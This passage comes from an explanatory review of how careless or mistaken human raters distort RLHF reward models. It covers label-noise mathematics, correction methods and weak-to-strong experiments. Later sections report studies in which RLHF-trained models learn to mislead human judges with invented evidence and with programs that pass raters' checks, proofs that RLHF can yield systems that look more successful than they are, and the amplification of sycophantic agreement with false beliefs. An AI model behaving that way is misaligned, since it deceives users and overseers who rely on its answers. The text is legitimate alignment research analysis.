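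OpenAI also hired a separate group of raters from the same suppliers without screening them. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. OpenAI had wanted its screened team to recognise what offends many different groups, and such a team may well disagree more. The unscreened raters might also have relied more on a shared surface cue. The agreement rates can't show which explanation is right, so they aren't enough to judge whether screening made the workforce better or worse.

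In another experiment, the researchers divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on the labels from four groups at a time. The models predicted the labels of raters in the remaining group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose labels they had trained on, so most of what they learned applied to new raters. This is reassuring if the models learned to recognise quality, but a shared preference for long answers would also carry over to new raters.

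More recent information about screening is often less useful. Bianet reports that Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, but a low acceptance rate may only mean that many people applied. Bianet also reports that hiring platforms of this kind use video interviews run by an AI avatar, which assesses the technical depth of answers but also counts "ums" and words per minute. Fluent speech is weak evidence that somebody will read two answers carefully. Wang and colleagues published more informative standards for HelpSteer3, which state what background raters needed for each type of pair.

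### How common the failures are

Press reports and leaked documents can establish that a rule existed or that a particular person cheated, but they are poor evidence of how often raters fail because they usually give a number of cases without the total. Scale's former manager remembered 800 spammers, but the published account doesn't give the size of the workforce. Similarly, whether nearly 1,000 mistaken bans is a large share would depend on whether there were 2,000 bans in total or 100,000.

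The available cases aren't a random sample either. Managers write memos about problems more often than about ordinary days, and dissatisfied workers have more reason to contact a journalist. Confidentiality agreements keep other workers silent, while companies have a commercial reason to play down bad data. Sehgal and colleagues did know the total number of submissions when they found that ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of those on Prolific, but those workers were mostly taking part in research, not rating answers under contract.

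A company could produce better figures by giving a random sample of its raters both very easy golden questions and hard ones that experts have verified. It could then publish the two failure rates by subject, which would be more informative than another count of banned accounts.

Occasionally, a rater admits to rating badly on purpose. One contractor who had trained models for several companies told 404 Media that they either ignored the answers and chose at random or deliberately chose the worst one. Choosing at random is what an unwilling rater does, but choosing the worst answer requires reading the answers and is closer to sabotage. The contractor had felt guilty at first but wasn't sure "how much of a difference it actually makes".

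## What random labels do to a reward model

Raters who choose at random do less harm than raters who choose the worse answer on purpose, because random choices favour neither answer. The careful labels still determine which answer gets the higher score. But random labels shrink the differences between scores, and measuring smaller differences takes more labels.

### Shrinking margins

When raters judge only a share η of the pairs and flip a coin on the rest, the better answer wins a share 1/2 + η(p − 1/2) of the labels, where p is a careful rater's chance of picking it. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training treats this share as the raters' real preference. With enough labels, the reward model learns the margin that would produce it:

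$$\text{learned margin} = \ln\frac{1 + \eta(2p - 1)}{1 - \eta(2p - 1)}$$

When half the labels are coin flips (η = 0.5), the better answer wins 69% of the labels at a true margin of 2, and the reward model learns a margin of 0.80. A true margin of 4 becomes 1.05. Even if one answer is so bad that no careful rater would choose it, coin flips give it a quarter of the labels, so the learned margin can't exceed ln 3, or 1.10.

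| True margin | Raters skip 20% of pairs (η = 0.8) | Raters skip half of the pairs (η = 0.5) | Raters judge every pair weakly (θ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.05 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| Ceiling | 2.20 | 1.10 | None |

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the same relation in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* and confirm it on a simulated pair with one clear winner. When they reversed 20% of the labels, ordinary training settled on an 80% chance that the better answer wins. Replacing 40% of the labels with coin flips would have the same effect, since half of the flips would pick the better answer.

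The weak judges in the last column, who follow the temperature model, halve every margin and impose no ceiling.

In every column, a larger true margin still produces a larger learned margin, so the answers stay in the same order. Given enough labels, a company that generates twenty answers and keeps the one with the highest score would lose nothing. Reinforcement learning, however, also depends on the size of the margins. Suppose a new habit improves 60% of a language model's answers by 2 points and makes the other 40% worse by 4 points. The true average score falls by 0.4. With half of the labels random, the learned average rises by 0.06, because the reward model scores a 4-point difference as only slightly larger than a 2-point difference. Training on these labels would encourage the habit, while training on the weak judges' labels would still discourage it.

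The formula applies when a model can fit each pair separately. In practice, each answer has a single score, so the margins have to add up. If A beats B by 2 points and B beats C by 2, then A beats C by 4, but the formula turns these margins into 0.80, 0.80 and 1.05, which do not add up. With the same number of labels for each pair, training would instead produce margins of 0.63, 0.63 and 1.26. The order is still right, but the largest margin is slightly above the ceiling for a pair fitted separately.

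Random labels also make small differences harder to measure. At a true margin of 0.2, careful raters pick the better answer 55% of the time. With η = 0.5, that answer gets only 52.5% of the labels. This halves its lead over an even split, so the company needs four times as many labels to measure the lead with the same relative precision. For the lead to be twice its standard error, the company would need about 1,600 labels instead of 400.

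For close pairs, the number of labels needed rises by a factor of 1/η², which is about 1.6 when η is 0.8 and 25 when η is 0.2. The increase is even larger when measuring the size of a large margin. At a true margin of 4 with η = 0.5, it takes more than 40 times as many labels, because careful raters rarely choose the worse answer and the few times they do are hard to detect among the random labels.

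*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves a similar result for language models trained directly on preferences. In its simplified setting, training on N labels still works if the share of reversed labels stays below a limit slightly under one half. The gap between that limit and one half shrinks roughly as √(log N / N), so halving it takes a little more than four times as many labels. The gap is wider when the examples are hard to tell apart.

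### Carelessness in one kind of prompt

The examples so far assume that raters skip every kind of pair equally often. Suppose instead that they read every pair about presentations but only half of the pairs about long programs, and label the rest at random. A true margin of 2 between two programs shrinks to 0.80, while a true margin of 1 between two answers about a presentation stays at 1. The reward model still ranks the programs correctly, but it undervalues good code compared with a warm tone.

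This matters because reinforcement learning usually penalises moving too far from the original language model. Training will therefore favour the changes that earn the most reward for a given amount of movement. Here it would change tone too much and code too little. Multiplying all the scores by the same number wouldn't fix this, because only the margins for programs have shrunk.

The average skip rate can be low even when raters skip much of one kind of task. If programs make up a fifth of the pairs and raters skip half of them, the overall rate is only 10%. A flat fee also gives raters a reason to skip long answers, which take the most effort to read.

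### When more noise becomes costly

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how a finished language model's performance declines as its labels get worse. They trained T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts and hold conversations. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. A larger model supplied the "true" scores, so the researchers knew the right label for every pair.

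They then introduced errors in three ways. In one version, they reversed a fixed share of the labels at random. In another, they used the temperature model, so errors were most common on close pairs. In the last, they added a random amount to each answer's score before choosing the winner.

The researchers measured how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising that share by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of the labels were wrong, but made it worse when half were.

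The number of labels needed grows faster as the share of random labels rises, which helps to explain the sudden drop. If all the wrong labels come from coin flips, raising the error rate from 10% to 20% lowers η from 0.8 to 0.6. For close pairs, the company then needs 2.8 times as many labels as with careful raters, up from 1.6 times. Raising the error rate from 40% to 45% lowers η from 0.2 to 0.1, and the requirement rises from 25 times to 100 times. The experiment had a fixed number of pairs, so there were no extra labels to compensate for the random ones.

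The paper's abstract says that 10 more points of noise can lower performance by 30 points, but omits that this happens only when the labels are already very bad. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) repeats the claim without that condition. On this evidence, a company whose wrong labels increase from 10% to 20% should expect performance to fall by less than 10 points. The exact figures may not apply to current models, which are far larger than T5-Large.

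Gao and colleagues also found that the three kinds of error did similar harm when they occurred at the same rate, and concluded that the rate matters more than the kind. But none of these errors consistently favours one type of answer. Even the random amounts added to the scores were equally likely to favour either answer. The finding therefore applies to the programmer who clicks at random, and perhaps to a rater with weak judgment, but not to the layman who always picks the answer that sounds like a doctor's.

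### Accuracy can hide the damage

A company that checks only whether its reward model ranks answers correctly may not notice that the margins between their scores have shrunk. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), reversing a moderate share of the labels hardly changed reward models' accuracy but moved their predicted probabilities towards 50%. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports the same pattern for the Anthropic-HH dataset. The margins shrank steadily as the researchers swapped more labels, but a small reward model's accuracy stayed above 61% until they had swapped more than 30%.

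With half of the labels swapped, the dataset contained no information about which answers were better. The reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.39 with answer length, compared with 0.16 with no labels swapped. So a reward model trained on random labels may rely on surface cues such as length rather than score answers at random.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how random errors in graded labels affect reward models. They replaced some of the labels in HelpSteer2, using seven grades from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better), with grades drawn at random. They then trained reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B on the altered dataset and measured their accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

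| Share of labels replaced with random grades | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 53.2% |

Replacing half of the labels with random ones lowered the RewardBench score by less than nine percentage points, which is consistent with the prediction that the reward model would mostly keep ranking answers in the same order. RewardBench doesn't measure whether the margins between the answers' rewards stayed the same size.

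Accuracy fell unevenly across categories. With half of the labels random, accuracy on safety questions fell only from 89.7% to 87.8%, perhaps because safety pairs tend to have a clear winner. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 80.4% to 61.9%, but it was higher, at 72.4%, when three-quarters of the labels were random, so the results for single categories are erratic.

Errors in only the strength of a preference did almost no harm. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved every label one step up or down the scale, accuracy was 84.6%. They call this "systematic" noise, but each label was equally likely to move in either direction, so these errors also tend to cancel out.

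### How many labels are wrong?

The harm depends on how many labels are wrong, and published estimates vary widely. Gao and colleagues give a range of 20% to 40%, which Cao and colleagues cite, as do Wang, Liu and colleagues. Most of the figures behind that range are for AI judges and reward models. The only one for people comes from one set of test questions, where crowdworkers mislabeled 19% to 37% of pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%.

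In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that flags doubtful labels, on five datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in Anthropic-HH and 48% in SHP, a Stanford dataset of human preferences.

A flagged label isn't necessarily careless or even wrong. If coin flips explained all of the 39% of labels flagged in Anthropic-HH, raters would have labeled 78% of the pairs without reading them. But raters who read everything would also choose the lower-scoring answer 39% of the time if every pair had a margin of 0.45. In their audit, Yeh, Tao and colleagues also traced many of the doubtful labels in this dataset to differences in taste.

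*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation with no careless raters, in which 33.6% of 300,000 labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model went to the lower-scoring answer. The results followed the same mathematical trend as with noiseless labels, only slightly less closely. Because the noise rate can be this high without careless raters, a company can't infer η from a published noise rate. It has to measure η itself, for example with very easy golden questions.

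### Putting the error rate into training

A company that knows η can build it into the training formula. The reward model predicts the probability p that a careful rater prefers A, and the formula converts this to 1/2 + η(p − 1/2) before comparing it with the label. Random labels then no longer shrink the learned margins. Wang, Liu and colleagues propose an equivalent correction, written in terms of the share of reversed labels.

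The researchers tested the correction by having reward models choose the best of 20 summaries from a small language model. GPT-5 then compared each chosen summary with the language model's ordinary output. When the researchers reversed 40% of the labels, summaries chosen by a standard reward model won 69.1% of the time, and those chosen by a corrected one won 77.5%. The correction also raised the win rate when they reversed no labels, from 79.4% to 82.8%, probably because the original labels already contained errors.

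Another correction, Robust DPO, subtracts the expected effect of the reversed labels. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains, it then divides the result by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the share of reversed labels. When the reversals come from coin flips, 1 − 2ε equals η. The division therefore amplifies random noise in the data more as η falls, and at η = 0 the correction is impossible because it would divide by zero.

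Companies seldom know the error rate precisely. Wang, Liu and colleagues prove that overestimating it is harmless with their method, but their proof assumes that every pair has an answer that all careful raters prefer. When careful raters legitimately disagree, overestimating the error rate exaggerates the majority's preference by treating the minority's view as error. Suppose nobody skips any pairs, 73% of careful raters prefer A, and the company wrongly believes that 20% of its labels are reversed. The correction turns 73% into 89%, which doubles the margin from 1 to about 2. If more than 80% of raters preferred A, the correction would treat them as unanimous and the margin could grow without limit.

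### Weighting each rater's labels

RE-PO, a method from Cao and colleagues, estimates each rater's reliability while it trains a language model. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it alternates between estimating which labels are correct and updating its estimates of the raters, but it also uses the language model's predictions.

Suppose a rater chose A, but the language model currently implies only a 20% chance that A is better. If her labels are right 90% of the time, RE-PO calculates a 69% chance that this one is right. If they are right only 60% of the time, the chance is 27%, so training gives her label a weight of 0.27 and the reversed label a weight of 0.73. RE-PO then updates its estimate of her reliability to the average weight on her original labels and repeats the process.

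Cao and colleagues tried this on MultiPref, which has 227 raters. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with reference answers, a Llama 3 model's win rate rose from 39.3% with ordinary DPO to 44.4%, and a Mistral model's rose from 26.4% to 28.8%.

Like other estimates based on labels, the reliability estimate doesn't separate effort from skill. It also gives each rater a single score for all subjects, so the layman's mistakes about medicine would lower the weight given to his good labels about tact. If the language model's predictions are wrong, correct labels will look like mistakes. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could cause this failure, but they didn't see it in their experiments.

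### A small set of trusted labels

Trusted labels provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own predictions. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) set aside 5% of the training labels as a clean set and added errors to the rest. Their method uses clean labels for similar answers to estimate two error rates for each item: the chance that a rater marks a good answer as bad, and the chance that she marks a bad one as good. It then corrects the training formula item by item.

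Each reward model's score is the share of variation in the true labels that it explained. On HelpSteer, ordinary training scored −0.19, which is worse than always predicting the average. CleanRM scored 0.34, and the best of 20 other methods scored 0.29. Replacing CleanRM's item-by-item estimates with a single error rate lowered its score to 0.10.

That drop is partly due to the experiment's design, because the researchers made errors more common on some items than on others. But real raters probably don't skip evenly either, and a single rate wouldn't show the problem with the long programs. CleanRM so far works only on ratings of single answers, and Pan and colleagues leave preference pairs to future work.

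### Removing suspect labels

A company can also clean its dataset before training. Gao and colleagues tried keeping only the pairs with a clear winner according to the true scores. This improved results when errors were concentrated on close pairs, even when it removed more than half of the data. It didn't help against labels reversed at random, because those are just as common on easy pairs. The best remedy therefore depends on the kind of error, even when the kind makes little difference to the harm. Discarding close pairs can reduce the errors of a weak judge but not those of someone who skips pairs at random.

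*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 methods for cleaning preference data on four datasets. In most tests, Yeh and Li trained a language model on the cleaned labels and had a separate reward model score its answers. The most dependable method used six reward models and removed a pair if more than half of them preferred the answer the rater had rejected. It produced the highest average score on all four datasets.

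Reversing the suspect labels usually worked less well than removing them. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average score was 6.3 without cleaning, 8.5 when the researchers removed the pairs the committee rejected, and 3.2 when they reversed their labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) had earlier found that reversing the most doubtful 20% of labels improved a reward model.

The results can differ because reversing a label helps only if the label is wrong. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had rejected and found that many had poor prompts, such as a simple greeting or a vague question, which reversing the label can't fix. In simulations for *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), reversal likewise helped when the errors were clear-cut.

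Cleaning the data sometimes lowered scores. Removing the HelpSteer2 labels that GPT-4o disagreed with lowered the average score from 6.5 to 5.7. Yeh and Li suggest that removing 20% to 30% of the data works best, but one method lowered the average score on UltraFeedback at every percentage they tried.

They also point out that nobody knows which of the removed labels were wrong. The improvement might come from removing bad prompts, and the reward model that scored the results may favor the same kinds of answers as the committee. As a further check, GPT-4o rated the answers from models trained on committee-cleaned data as equal or better in 65% to 77% of comparisons. This figure includes ties, so it would be above 50% even if the two models were equally good and sometimes tied.

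### Which methods assume errors without direction

Many of these corrections work best when errors don't favour particular kinds of answer. Robust DPO uses one error rate for the whole dataset, and RE-PO uses one for each rater. Wang, Liu and colleagues show that their correction can also handle error rates that vary from prompt to prompt, but only if the rate stays below one half everywhere. If most laymen wrongly choose the confident answer about digoxin, the error rate on that pair is above one half, and the correction would strengthen their mistake.

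*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports that Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO when researchers reversed at least 20% of the labels to make shorter answers win more often.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses features of each pair, such as length, to estimate the chance that its label is reversed. It can therefore account for systematic errors if the company has included the right feature. CleanRM doesn't need the feature to be specified in advance, because it compares raters' labels with trusted ones. For medical answers, though, those trusted labels would have to come from someone like the pharmacist.

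## What sincere but mistaken labels do to a reward model

Random labels shrink the differences between the scores a reward model gives to answers, but the model still ranks the answers correctly. If many raters make the same mistake, the ranking can be reversed, and collecting more labels then only makes the wrong ranking more certain.

### How a shared mistake reverses the order

Suppose raters compare a correct short answer with a wrong long one. Careful raters make up 60% of the workforce and pick the correct answer 65% of the time. The other 40% sincerely take length as a sign of thoroughness and pick the correct answer only 10% of the time. The correct answer gets 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 43% of the labels. A reward model trained only on the careful raters' labels would learn a margin of 0.62 in favour of the correct answer. The margin falls to −0.28 when the model is trained on everyone's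 labels, so the wrong answer gets the higher score.

With 25 labels, the correct answer has about a 24% chance of winning the majority. With 101 labels the chance falls to 8%, and with 401 labels to about 0.2%. If the 40% had flipped coins instead, the correct answer would have won 59% of the labels, and collecting more labels would have raised its chance of winning the majority.

The order in this example reverses once 28% of raters judge by length. If the correct answer were so much better that careful raters picked it 95% of the time, the order would not reverse until 53% of raters judged by length. Shared mistakes are therefore most likely to reverse the order on pairs that careful raters find close.

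The mistake also spreads to new answers, because a reward model learns which features winning answers tend to have. Suppose the correct answer is the longer one in half of the pairs, and the raters who judge by length pick the longer answer 90% of the time. The last two rows of the table show how many points a reward model would give for correctness and for length if it scored answers only on those two features.

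| | 40% of raters judge by length | 40% of raters flip coins |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer wins when it is longer | 75% | 59% |
| Correct answer wins when it is shorter | 43% | 59% |
| Correct answer wins overall | 59% | 59% |
| Points for being correct | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Points for being longer | 0.69 | 0 |

The two workforces make the same number of errors, but their labels produce very different reward models. The model trained on the coin-flippers' labels rewards only correctness, while the one trained on labels from raters who judge by length rewards length more than correctness. Reinforcement learning with that second model would encourage padding.

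If the company corrected for coin flips on the assumption that 40% of its labels were random, the short answer's 43% would become 38%.

### Equal error rates, different results

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested how much the pattern of errors matters. They replaced the human rater with a weak model and trained a stronger model, the student, on its labels. In one experiment with science questions, they set up the student so that it could copy the weak model's mistakes exactly, and it ended up hardly more accurate than the weak model. They then took correct labels and reversed some at random to match the weak model's error rate. A student trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels.

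When researchers added random errors to weak-model labels that already contained errors the student could copy, the student ended up about as accurate as the weak model had been before the addition. Training had averaged out the random errors but kept the patterned ones.

Burns and colleagues also varied which labels were wrong in a range of language tasks while keeping the error rate the same. In some versions they reversed labels at random, and in others they reversed the labels of the longest or shortest items. The student's accuracy varied widely across these versions. The student began to copy the errors especially quickly when they were all on the longest items, a pattern that is easy to learn.

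The results for reward models were discouraging. Burns and colleagues used the preference data behind ChatGPT's reward models to measure how far the student closed the accuracy gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on the original labels. If the weak model were right 60% of the time and the strong one 80%, for example, a student that was right 62% of the time would have closed 10% of the gap. Students usually closed about 10% and almost never more than 20%. On ordinary language tasks, the largest students often closed more than half.

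When the student was much stronger than the weak model, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, because it started copying the weak model's errors. Stopping at the best point would have closed about five more percentage points of the performance gap, but finding that point requires the true labels. Adding a term to the training loss that reinforced the student's own confident predictions helped greatly on many language tasks. Burns and colleagues found no method that worked in every setting, and reward models remained far from closing the gap.

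These weak supervisors were small models from the GPT-4 family, and their errors may differ from a layman's. Burns and colleagues point out that future models may have learned human habits of judgment very well, which would make human mistakes easier for them to copy than a small model's.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) considers strong models trained on a weak model's labels to predict a number. It proves that the strong model's error is lower than the weak model's by at least the amount by which the strong model fails to fit those labels. A strong model that reproduces every weak label therefore does no better than the weak model.

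More recent tests have included people again. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) used small language models and people under time limits to simulate unreliable examples and comparisons. With this unreliable data, refining the labels over several rounds mattered more than training on preferences.

### Confident answers with hidden errors

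A confident tone can mislead raters, just as length can. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively. Raters from Prolific then marked factual errors, and the researchers checked roughly 60 answers of each kind themselves.

The researchers found factual errors in 12.5% of the cautious answers, and the raters reported them in 7.1%. In the assertive answers, the researchers found errors in 24.6% and the raters in only 2.2%. Answers written without any instruction about tone fell in between, at 20.3% and 4.3%. The samples are small, but the difference between raters and researchers is too large to be sampling error. Separate groups of raters judged overall quality and assertiveness, and the two scores correlated at 0.68. Some of that correlation may be because better answers also sound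 more assertive.

The raters may have lacked skill or effort, but they weren't clicking blindly. When Hosking and colleagues showed them an answer to a different prompt next to a relevant one, they rated the irrelevant answer lower over 97% of the time. Noticing an irrelevant answer only takes reading, though, while finding a factual error can take a search. Hosking and colleagues instructed raters to check facts with Google or Wikipedia and paid them 60 pence per pair of answers. Median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater probably spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two answers. Some raters may have read everything carefully and still saved time by not checking the facts.

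Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ruled out this explanation more convincingly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They studied the effects of training a language model on imperfect human approval. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program.

The researchers used two reward models for the passages. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, made without a time limit, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they had no suitable dataset of human judgments, so they simulated the judgments. Because a pilot study had shown that people usually test a program with two or three simple inputs, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

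They then hired 35 people through Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the arguments, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. Each person judged answers one at a time as correct or incorrect, without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after training. The table shows how often these raters accepted wrong answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

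| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training mainly made the models' wrong answers more persuasive and hardly made their answers more accurate. The models supported wrong choices with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments, and they wrote incorrect programs that passed every test the raters tried. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This comparison is good evidence that the flaws in the reward caused the problem.

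The raters didn't put in less effort after training. They earned $3 for a correct judgment about a passage, $1.50 for a wrong one, and $9 for a confident correct judgment about a program. They used their full three minutes on the passages before and after training. On programs, they spent slightly more time after training (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but they were wrong more often.

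The raters couldn't judge many answers partly because they had only three minutes, and a passage of 5,000 tokens (word pieces) takes roughly fifteen minutes to read. The experiment can't show how well they would have done with an hour. The models were also small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for raters who see only part of what a system does. It proves that, under certain conditions, RLHF is guaranteed to produce a system that looks more successful than it is, makes an extra effort to impress the rater, or does both.

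### From a slight bias to flattery

Raters may also favour answers that agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how this bias passes from labels to a finished model. The paper uses "sycophancy" to mean agreeing with a user's false belief.

Suppose a user writes that digoxin is safe with clarithromycin and asks only about the dose. Some answers accept this belief and others correct it. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 57% of the time, the reward model gives agreement an advantage of 0.28, as it gave the wrong long answer above. In the simple case where the answers within each group all have the same score, reinforcement learning changes the odds of agreement as follows:

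$$\text{odds after training} = \text{odds before training} \times e^{\beta \times \text{advantage}}$$

Here β measures how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original model. If the original model agreed with the false belief 20% of the time, the trained model would agree about 50% of the time at β = 5 and 80% at β = 10. A small bias in the labels can therefore cause a large bias in behaviour. But a model that originally agreed only 1% of the time would agree only 4% of the time at β = 5, because training would have few agreeing answers to reinforce.

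When the pairs differ, the outcome depends on how strongly raters prefer an answer as well as which answer they usually prefer. Shapira and colleagues show that, under gentle training, the average log-odds across pairs of agreeing and correcting answers determines whether training favours agreement or correction. Suppose raters prefer agreement 60% of the time on nine pairs, but only 2% of the time on a tenth, where agreeing is obviously dangerous. The log-odds of preferring agreement total 3.65 for the first nine pairs and are −3.89 for the tenth, so the reward model would slightly favour correction overall. Stronger training can reverse this if a few agreeing answers have unusually high scores.

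The researchers tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that supported the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that supported the mistake scored higher on average. The researchers then generated several new answers per question and kept the one with the highest score. As they generated more answers per question, the one they kept supported the mistake more often on those questions and less often on the others.

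This supports the account of how training amplifies a bias, but it doesn't establish where the bias came from. Shapira and colleagues suggest that some raters find agreement more supportive, even if they know the user is wrong, and that others share the user's misconception. Only the second group is unable to judge the pair. The researchers expect, but haven't tested, that the bias is worst when users rate answers to their own prompts, since a user who holds a false belief is likely to reward agreement with it.

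They also propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the simple case above, a penalty of 0.28 would cancel the advantage exactly. They prove that the right penalty keeps sycophancy from rising while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't train a model this way. The company would also need a reliable way to tell when the user is wrong, and a layman who can't judge the digoxin pair couldn't make that judgment.

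### Correcting a bias with trusted labels

A company may have many biased labels and a few that it trusts. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the trusted labels to measure the bias in the others and decide how much to remove. Removing all of it isn't always best, because a few trusted labels give only a rough measurement.

At each step of training, the method compares how the trusted and the biased labels for the same pairs would change the model. It then removes a share a of the bias:

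$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

B is the size of the bias and S/n is the random error from having only n trusted labels. With S = 1, n = 50 and B² = 0.01, the method should remove a third of the bias. With 500 trusted labels, it should remove 83%, because the measurement is more reliable. In practice, the company estimates the best share during training.

Frankel and colleagues simulated a teacher that scored answers on 20 features but gave those features slightly wrong weights. The teacher labeled 5,000 pairs, and another 50 labels came from the true scores, with some random error. Because the teacher's weights were always wrong in the same direction, adding more of its labels couldn't remove the error. Their method relied mostly on the teacher when the bias was small and corrected for the bias more as it grew.

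They also trained a reward model on real preference data, with human labels for 5% of the pairs and labels from a weaker reward model for the rest. The weaker model's errors were concentrated on long or heavily formatted answers. The table shows the share of held-out human labels that the trained model matched.

| Weaker model's agreement with people | Human labels only | All labels pooled | *ABC-Align* |
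|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 71% |

Pooling the labels worked when the weaker model was fairly good, but at 66% agreement it was already worse than using the human labels alone. *ABC-Align* did best in every row of the table. Puzzlingly, the results were better with the 74% teacher than with the 82% one, and even an untrained model with chance agreement seemed to help by five points. Small differences in the table therefore deserve little weight.

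The experiment used models rather than people as teachers, and it treated the human labels as correct. If a few careful laymen supplied the trusted labels for the digoxin pair, those labels would contain the same mistake as the untrusted ones, and the method would measure no bias.

### Modelling what a rater can know

Another approach is to adjust the Bradley-Terry formula for a rater's knowledge. The 2024 workshop paper *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* does this by accounting for how well a rater's label is likely to match her true preferences. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did. That is a change in the right direction, but it doesn't show how many more answers the models would rank correctly.

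One such adjustment multiplies the margin by a reliability between 0 and 1 for each rater and subject. The layman might get 0.9 for tact and 0 for drug interactions. At 0, his label on the digoxin pair has no effect on training, whether he guessed or trusted the confident answer. A cautious middle value such as 0.5 would be a mistake here, because a label that is usually wrong would still push the scores in the wrong direction.

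A single reliability score for each rater wouldn't be enough. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes versions of the Bradley-Terry model in which a rater's trust value can be negative, so that training reverses her labels. This works for a saboteur or someone who has misread the scale. But suppose the layman is right on 90% of general pairs and 10% of medical ones, and a fifth of his pairs are medical. He is right 74% of the time overall, so his trust value would be positive and training wouldn't reverse his medical labels, most of which favour the wrong answer.

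The company could also model the shortcut. In the opening example, it would assume that 40% of raters judge by length and pick the correct short answer only 10% of the time, then calculate how often the other raters picked it. This recovers the careful raters' 65%, but the result depends on the assumed share. An assumed share of 20% would give 51%. A share of 10% would give 47%, which still ranks the answers wrongly, and a share of 50% would give 76%, which exaggerates the preference.

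*Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* takes a more general approach and models what raters believe. If the company knows that the layman believes the antibiotic is harmless, it can infer that he wanted a safe answer and misjudged which one was safe, rather than that he is indifferent to poisoning. The paper also examines when a label remains ambiguous even with a model of the rater's beliefs. It proposes a looser requirement than an exact model of every rater, along with a preliminary plan to use the internal workings of large AI models. Labels that favour long answers illustrate the difficulty, because a rater may wrongly believe that long answers contain more information or may simply enjoy reading them.

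A company can also try to change how raters judge. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how each label affects a reward model's results on a small set labeled by an expert. It uses these estimates to adjust how much weight a non-expert gives to different qualities of an answer. The raters in this experiment were simulated, and each could see an accurate score for every quality. The method could plausibly help a real rater who gives too much weight to length. But telling the layman to give correctness more weight wouldn't help, because he can't see which medical answer is correct.

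### Does the motive determine the kind of error?

Knowing whether a rater is unwilling or unable isn't enough to tell whether their errors are random, with no consistent direction, or systematic, repeatedly favouring the same feature. The programmer who clicks without reading is unwilling and makes random errors, and the layman who trusts a doctor's tone is unable and makes systematic ones, but it is easy to find raters who don't fit this pattern.

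| | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling rater | Clicks at random to finish sooner | Clicks on the longer answer without reading |
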